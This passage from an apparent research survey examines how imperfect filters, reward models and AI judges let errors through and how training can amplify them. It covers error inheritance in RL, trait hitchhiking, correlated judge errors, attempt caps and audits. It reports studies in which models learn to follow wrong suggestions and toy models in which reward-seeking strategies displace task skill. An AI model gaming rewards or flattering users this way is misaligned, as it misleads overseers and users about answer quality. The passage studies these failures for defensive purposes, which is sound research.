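Li, Pandey and Chen offer a possible explanation for these conflicting results. The derivation of inheritance assumes that the model can change its answer to one question without affecting the others, but real models use the same parameters for every question. If training makes a wrong answer more likely on questions where the filter accepts it, the answer also tends to become more likely on questions where the filter rejects it, and training on those questions then makes it less likely.

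A simple calculation shows which push is stronger. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every question, the filter accepts that answer on a share *u* of the questions, and a share *V* of all the model's answers pass. Where the filter accepts the wrong answer, its reward is 1 − *V* above average. Where the filter rejects it, its reward is *V* below average. The average push is

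*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*.

The wrong answer becomes more common if the share of questions on which the filter accepts it is larger than the model's overall pass rate, and less common if that share is smaller. Because the pass rate rises during training, an error that the filter accepts on 30% of questions could spread at first, then become less common once more than 30% of answers pass. The miss rate does not appear in the formula. In a real model, the questions on which the model makes the error most often count for more, so an error can spread even if the filter accepts it on few questions, as long as the model makes it mainly on those questions.

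Within a single question, ordinary training also favours whichever accepted answer the model already gives more often, because it takes small steps and reinforces frequent answers more. This helps the right answer on questions the model usually gets right, and the wrong one on questions where its accepted mistakes outnumber its correct answers.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues built a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. A network with about 100,000 parameters learned to multiply single digits on 64 problems. On each problem, the filter accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while the number of errors in the filter stayed the same. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong.

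After training, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and the network was right 97% of the time. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0%, and the network was right 84% of the time.

That rise is not solid evidence of amplification. The shares in the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% with a median of 11%, which is lower than before training, and without the single worst run the average would also be 11%. Clear amplification appeared only with other training settings:

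| Training method | Change when each problem has its own wrong answer | Change when all problems share one |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −10 points | +3 points |
| Step size about three times larger | −10 points | +60 points |
| Sampling eight answers per problem | −10 points | +66 points |

The third method is the closest to how developers train large models. With even larger steps, the unshared wrong answers also spread, and accuracy on those problems fell to 28%. Under every setting in which training worked, an error ended up worse the more problems shared it, but the settings determined whether it ended up above or below its starting level.

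The researchers then gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing learned on one problem could affect another. The number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered, which is strong evidence that shared parameters caused the difference. They also added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong enough penalty restored exact inheritance, with the bad share staying at its original level and accuracy at 82%. Without the penalty, the bad share fell by 10 points and accuracy was 98%.

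In another experiment, the filter accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to that problem. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One rejected the shared answer, and the other rejected all the unique answers. With the larger step size, average accuracy was 38 percentage points higher after rejecting the shared answer than after rejecting the unique ones, and rejecting the shared answer was better in nine of ten runs. In the main setting the advantage was 8 points, most of which also appeared when the problems did not share parameters. After either repair, the filter accepted at least 97% of the network's answers, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have known which repair was better.

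This fits much of the earlier evidence. Zhang's leaky tests had different gaps in each exercise, so a program that exploited one gap did not help on the others, and the errors did not spread. The features that Egashira and colleagues planted, by contrast, worked on every question. The weak medical judge often gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, so partial answers could help on nearly any rubric. Sharing across questions presumably also explains how a model could withstand reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, since what it learned from the other 60% carried over.

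The toy task matches the earlier studies imperfectly, though. Isolated errors usually shrank in the toy task, whereas in two of Zhang's three model families they merely failed to grow. Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and note that nobody has estimated how widely the relevant errors are shared in those earlier studies. They planted their wrong answers in the starting model as identical strings, while a large language model's shared errors are more likely to be loose habits of reasoning or presentation. The simple calculation also leaves out other influences that were about as large in their experiment.

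### Which traits spread

The same reasoning applies to traits the filter doesn't check. Suppose half of all plans are long, and long plans pass 60% of the time and short ones 40%, perhaps because careful planners write more. If the next batch copies the plans that passed, 60% of it will be long, although nobody rewarded length.

Biologists have a general formula for this, which George Price published in 1970. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average of the trait is E[*s*] before the step and E[ω*s*] after it. Because the probabilities still add up to 1, ω averages 1, so the change is

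E[ω*s*] − E[ω]E[*s*] = covariance of ω and *s*.

A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in the answers that training reinforces. The full Price equation has a second term for traits whose value changes during a training step, such as a pattern of activity inside the model. That term is zero for any trait that can be measured from the answer alone, such as its length.

The previous section's formula for the rising acceptance rate is a special case in which the trait is the pass probability and ω is that probability divided by its average.

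Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer attributed to another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so this filter made no errors. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Agreeing with the suggestion had often led to a correct answer, so training reinforced agreement as well as correctness. The sum of the covariances estimated at each step closely matched the measured change.

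A bad habit can therefore spread even when every accepted answer is right. Soubki and colleagues also confirmed in a simulation the formula's main limit, which is that a trait cannot spread if no answer displays it, however useful it would be.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot settle whether training inherits or amplifies errors. It takes the factors ω as given, and these already include every effect of shared parameters, step size and penalties. It can still be used to measure, at each step, whether training is favouring a particular trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) goes further with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that is meant to identify the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. The hope is to use such measurements to find the causes of undesirable traits and remove them.

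*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that training on more varied tasks makes it more likely that reasoning about how to get a high reward will take over from reasoning about how to do the task. A strategy of seeking reward can earn it on every task, while a skill specific to one task earns it only there. In this respect the strategy is much like the wrong answer that the filter accepted on all 64 multiplication problems. In the toy model, the strategy can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

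## What reduces the bad share of what is accepted?

Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows that the bad share of what a filter accepts depends on two ratios:

bad accepted / good accepted = (bad submitted / good submitted) × (miss rate / pass rate of good proposals).

In the first example, this is 4 × 5/90, or about 0.22 bad plans for each good one. A remedy reduces the bad share only if it lowers one of these ratios. Some common remedies instead mainly limit the risk of accepting any bad plans, or find bad plans after acceptance.

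### Capping the number of attempts

A limit on attempts keeps *n* small in the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets such limits for fingerprint and face scanners in its login standard. A scanner may match at most one impostor in 10,000. After five failures in a row, or ten if it can detect fakes such as photographs, it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, it must stop accepting scans. At the maximum match rate, 50 tries give an impostor a 0.5% chance of being accepted. That rate is for impostors who make no effort to resemble the owner, so a skilled impostor would have a better chance.

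For many other ways of logging in, the standard allows up to 100 failures in a row on one account. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of success, but one who does this on each of 10,000 accounts has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. The standard also recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker can make 99 guesses a day and has a 3.5% chance of getting in over a year if nothing else stops the attack.

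A cap on attempts limits honest proposers' chances to retry after a wrongful rejection. If a filter wrongly rejects 10% of good proposals, a single attempt shuts out 10% of them, while three independent attempts shut out only 0.1%. For a random generator working on one problem, a cap leaves the bad share of acceptances unchanged. Over many problems, it lowers that share because late acceptances come mostly from hard problems. This is why the best limits that Stroebl and colleagues calculated for code were often low.

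### Tightening the standard

A filter can also allow more attempts but make each one harder to pass, as inspectors do with resubmitted lots. Similarly, clinical researchers who check their results several times during a trial divide the false-positive risk they tolerate among the checks. This is called alpha-spending, and *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024) extends it to repeated replications of a study.

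*Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) describes how to divide the error budget when the number of attempts has no limit. Each attempt can use a fixed fraction of the remaining budget, such as half.

To see the cost to honest proposers, suppose a reviewer gives plans scores that follow a bell curve, and that good plans score three standard deviations higher than bad ones on average. A higher pass mark then rejects more plans of both kinds. This table shows what happens when someone resubmits the same plan and gets a fresh, independent score each time:

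| Rule | Good plan passes first time | Good plan passes in the end | Bad plan passes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a 5% miss rate | 91% | 91% | 5% |
| Five attempts at 5% | 91% | over 99.9% | 23% |
| Five attempts at 1% | 75% | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| Five attempts, starting at 2.5% and halving | 85% | 99.8% | 4.8% |

Honest proposers do better with several strict attempts than with one lenient attempt that carries about the same risk, although more of them need a second try. The benefit disappears if the reviewer gives an unchanged plan the same score every time. The first result is then final, and a 1% standard shuts out 25% of good plans instead of 9%.

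Clinical trials often use a strict threshold at early checks and a more lenient one later. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a common formula, named after O'Brien and Fleming, that limits the chance of a false positive to 0.3% in the first half of a trial, out of 5% overall. Later checks can be more lenient because they use data from more patients. A resubmitted plan has no such extra evidence, and its earlier rejection counts against it.

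In the earlier model of mathematical answers by Rao, Yu and colleagues, an answer that first passes at attempt *n* is wrong with probability *np*/(1 + *np*), where *p* is the miss rate at attempt *n*, even if the miss rate varies between attempts. To keep this probability constant, the standard must tighten so that the miss rate falls in proportion to 1/*n*. At the tenth attempt, it must be a tenth of what it was at the first. This calculation optimistically assumes that the stricter filter still accepts every right answer.

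This rule keeps the bad share steady, but the risk of at least one bad acceptance still grows. If the miss rate starts at 5% and every answer is bad, that risk reaches 23% after 100 attempts and keeps rising slowly. Staying within a fixed total error budget requires tightening the standard faster, until practically nothing passes. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls this alpha-death and attributes it to the goal of avoiding even one false acceptance, which is much more demanding than keeping the bad share low. A 5% bad share allows a few mistakes among a hundred good acceptances. A related method, alpha-investing, therefore adds to the budget after each acceptance.

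### New names and patient proposers

Limits tied to a name fail when people can easily get new ones. Under the halving rule, someone who makes one attempt under each of 20 names always faces the initial 2.5% miss rate and has a 40% chance of getting a bad plan accepted. Changing a rejected plan just enough for it to count as new has the same effect.

Academic authors can usually resubmit a rejected paper under their own names. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, model authors who know how good their papers are and reviewers who judge them with random error. Suppose acceptance at a top conference is worth *V* times as much as a guaranteed place elsewhere, each round of delay multiplies that value by δ, and a paper has a probability *q* of acceptance in each round. Submitting it until it gets in is worthwhile if

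*q* > (1 − δ)/(*V* − δ).

If acceptance is worth three times as much as the alternative and each round of delay reduces its value by 10%, authors should keep resubmitting any paper with more than a 4.8% chance of acceptance per round. If the delay reduces the value by only 1%, the threshold falls to 0.5%. All these papers eventually get in, so the conference has to set its standard above the quality it wants. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the resubmission gap. It grows with the conference's prestige, the reviewers' errors and the authors' patience, and a program that loses almost nothing by resubmitting is in effect more patient than any author.

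Limiting resubmissions or passing earlier reviews on to the next reviewers mainly reduced the number of reviews the conference needed, while quality stayed the same or improved slightly. Zhang and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary because they tried it only in a model where every paper is either good or bad.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose a proposal must pass two filters, each with a 5% miss rate. If their misses are independent, both accept a bad proposal 0.25% of the time. If they miss exactly the same proposals, the rate is still 5%. In between, with φ for the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

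*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).

Here are the results for the 1,000 plans in the first example, assuming that wrongful rejections are correlated to the same degree:

| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Joint miss rate | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 162 | 2 | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 169 | 17 | 9% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 180 | 40 | 18% |

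The middle row uses the average correlation between AI judges' errors that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. At that correlation, a second reviewer cuts the miss rate by a little more than half rather than by a factor of 20.

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula converts the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges it is

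*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. This is the origin of the statement in the survey by Gupta and Joshi that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 votes.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority, but identifying that judge requires the correct answers. Reliable methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

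Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since people disagree about many of the sentence pairs. But the judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity explains little of the result. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it does not mean that nine judges would all miss an error as often as two independent judges would.

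Similar studies differ on how much a panel helps. Ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6, but the panel still beat every individual member. The average correlation between members was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's main test, correlations within and between families differed much less, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers.

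### When a majority vote makes things worse

Repeated judging can lower precision even when every judge is better than chance. Let *T*₁ be the probability that one call to a judge accepts a right answer, and *F*₁ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Let *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the same probabilities for the majority of *k* calls. Iyengar proves that, with many candidate answers to choose from, the majority has lower precision than a single call exactly when

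*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers convince a judge three times out of four, and the rest only one time in 20. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over enough calls accepts 60%, because it almost always accepts the convincing ones. If 40% of all answers are right, and judges always accept 90% of those and always reject the other 10%, the extra calls don't change which right answers are accepted, and precision drops from 56% to 50%.

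Precision can rise even when a filter accepts more wrong answers. If each call instead accepts every right answer with probability 60%, a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of them. The vote also accepts more of the wrong answers, but precision still rises from 46% to 53%.

In competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. When Iyengar pooled all the problems, going from one call to nine multiplied acceptances of wrong answers by 1.052 and of right answers by 1.026, which met the condition for a loss. The loss was very small. Nine calls lowered precision on 61% of the problems, but average precision per problem hardly changed. On the graduate-level science questions, nine calls raised precision on 86% of them, and the average rose from 57% to 64%. Testing the condition on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong could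 show whether extra calls are worth making.

### A different kind of check

A second check helps most when it relies on something the first doesn't. In drug discovery, *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this with molecules that scored highly in a search for inhibitors of AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. Wu and colleagues rescored the molecules with other physical methods, including one that treats the surrounding water differently. They had 128 molecules made and tested, including 39 that the rescoring had flagged as likely artefacts.

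| | Tested | Inhibited AmpC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely artefacts | 39 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 89 | 51 (57%) |

Without the rescoring, 40% of the 128 molecules would have been hits. The flags covered half of the 77 inactive molecules and no active ones. Because only 39 molecules were flagged, the true rate of active molecules among flagged ones could still be as high as about 7%. Most of the hits were weak, and only 19 were known to bind reasonably tightly.

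The method lost some good molecules in other searches. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes its use on data from nine of them, where it flagged 7% to 19% of the top scorers. In three of the nine, the flagged molecules included one potent binder. Methods that used more computation were not always better checks. One of them found at most 24 of the artefacts and wrongly flagged nine real binders, while another found 37 and wrongly flagged none.

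*Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors* reports a similar success with 88 molecules that chemists had already tested. The original scores could not separate hits from failures, but a detailed calculation of binding strength ranked all six real hits in its top 12. This test was less demanding than a prediction because the results were already known.

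A second check is not necessarily useful just because it differs from the first. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, two AI models that predict how proteins and molecules fit together were worse than docking at recognising the 247 real inhibitors among 1,293 molecules tested against AmpC. They might still be useful as a second check if they fail on different molecules than docking does, but we can't tell whether they do from each method's accuracy alone.

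An extra filter can also discard nearly as large a share of the good proposals as of the bad ones. In *Skill-File-Guided Virtual Screening*, a standard filter for suspicious chemical groups removed 53% of the decoys and 43% of the 1,000 known active molecules, so the share of active molecules rose only from 9.2% to 10.9%. The filter is usually meant to exclude molecules that mislead laboratory tests or make poor drugs, so there may have been other good reasons to remove some of the active molecules.

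For rankers, the second check can be a penalty for unusual proposals, since a score is least reliable on cases unlike those it was developed for. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce part of a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. They then subtracted the network's error, which is larger on unusual answers, from the score. With 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On a set of unrelated reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. Such a penalty also lowers the scores of answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

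### Giving less feedback

Withholding reasons makes it harder for an adaptive generator to find a blind spot, but also harder to find a good plan. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no choices, it raises the average number of submissions from six to about 512. The reviewer can't give reasons only when they would lead to a good plan, because it mistakes some bad plans for good ones.

The limit proved by Dwork and colleagues can be used to decide how much feedback to give. If any proposal fixed in advance has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being a false acceptance, nine yes-or-no verdicts can raise the next proposal's chance to at most about 0.5%. Many generators will stay far below this limit, so it may be needlessly strict for honest proposers. The Ladder and the reusable holdout restrict feedback but withhold less useful information, because they still report clear improvements or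 discrepancies.

Feedback can also improve the base rate by leading people to drop weak proposals. Zhang and colleagues modelled authors who were unsure how good their papers were. These authors learned more from their reviews than they would from a bare rejection, and could stop submitting weak papers.

### Auditing a sample of acceptances

An audit is a careful, independent check of some of the proposals that have passed. If a share *s* of acceptances is bad and the auditor recognises every bad one, a random sample of *m* contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ. If 2% are bad, the auditor would need to check 149 acceptances for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Estimating the share to within about one percentage point takes about 750 checks, and having the same 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one acceptance in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

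These numbers don't depend on how many proposals the filter has accepted, provided the sample is a small part of the total, but they do depend on the auditor's independence from the original reviewer. Among the 5,519 accepted plans in the example with evasive plans, 2.2% were bad, so a perfect auditor would need 138 checks to find one. If the original reviewer did the audit, most evasive plans would pass again, so finding a bad plan would take about 300 checks, and the estimated bad share would be about 1%.

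Using an AI model as the auditor saves only some of the human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for its bias can at most halve the number of reliable labels needed.

An audit by itself barely changes the bad share. Checking 149 of the 5,519 plans would remove about three of the 119 bad ones. Using the results to repair the filter helps more. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of leaky programming tests, checking 16 programs per exercise showed where false acceptances would occur, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those acceptances.

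A random sample is necessary for an unbiased estimate of the bad share, but targeted checks may correct more errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned from its own majority answers. Its accuracy did not collapse when the researchers supplied correct labels for a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems, but it did when they chose the 20% at random. Checks may need to be very frequent when a model trains against a filter it can exploit. In another experiment, consulting a trusted checker at every tenth step allowed some stalled models to recover, but preventing a collapse required consulting it at every second step.

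### Fewer bad proposals or fewer misses

Halving the number of bad proposals and halving the miss rate have the same effect on the bad share if nothing else changes. Better still is to replace bad proposals with good ones, as the 1,000 plans from the first example show:

| Change | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| Halve the miss rate | 180 | 20 | 10% |
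| Remove half of the bad plans | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Replace half of the bad plans with good ones | 540 | 20 | 3.6% |

Removing bad plans also leaves 400 fewer to review, whereas a stricter standard usually rejects more good plans. But a reviewer who sees fewer bad plans may miss a larger share of them, as people did in the searches for rare targets.

The bad share depends more on which bad plans are removed than on how many. In the example with evasive plans, removing 2,000 plainly bad plans reduces the bad share from 2.2% to 1.8%, while removing 50 evasive ones reduces it to 1.4%. Repairs to a filter showed a similar pattern in the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, where rejecting one shared error helped more than rejecting as many unrelated errors.

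A better generator may also need a new pass mark. Iyengar compared wrong mathematical answers from a stronger and a weaker Llama model. At a fixed pass mark, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's with 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar adjusted the pass mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, that number fell to nine, which is what chance would produce. A test suite that only passes or fails programs has no pass mark to adjust, so someone has to write better tests.

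Proposers can sometimes improve the base rate themselves. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, making reviews slightly more accurate, or authors slightly better at judging their own work, improved the conference much more than adding reviews did. Using more than three reviews per paper rarely helped. A higher standard can even raise the acceptance rate, because authors who expect rejection stop submitting.

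### Accepting nothing

A filter can help and still not be good enough to act on. The original reviewer passes 4.5 good plans for each bad one, so if a bad plan does eight times as much harm as a good plan does good, the user should accept none of the plans it passes. Adding a second reviewer with a correlation of 0.39 raises the ratio to about ten, which makes accepting them worthwhile.

A user can also leave only the doubtful cases undecided. If Kohli's judges had answered only when all nine agreed, their error rate would have dropped from 28% to 9.1%, but they would have given no answer on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli also mentions Trust or Escalate, which uses one model's confidence to decide when to ask a person. Rules like these can't catch a wrong answer that every judge confidently accepts.

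Rejecting proposals also discards some good work. Iyengar studied an AI agent that gets one attempt at fixing each software fault. Submitting every fix resolved 32.5% of the faults, while submitting only those that an AI judge approved resolved 25.1%. The judge helped when the agent had several attempts, and the best pass mark was lenient with two attempts and stricter with four or more. These comparisons count a wrong fix as no worse than no fix. If the judge also stopped half of the wrong fixes, using it on a single attempt would be worthwhile if a wrong fix did more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one did good.
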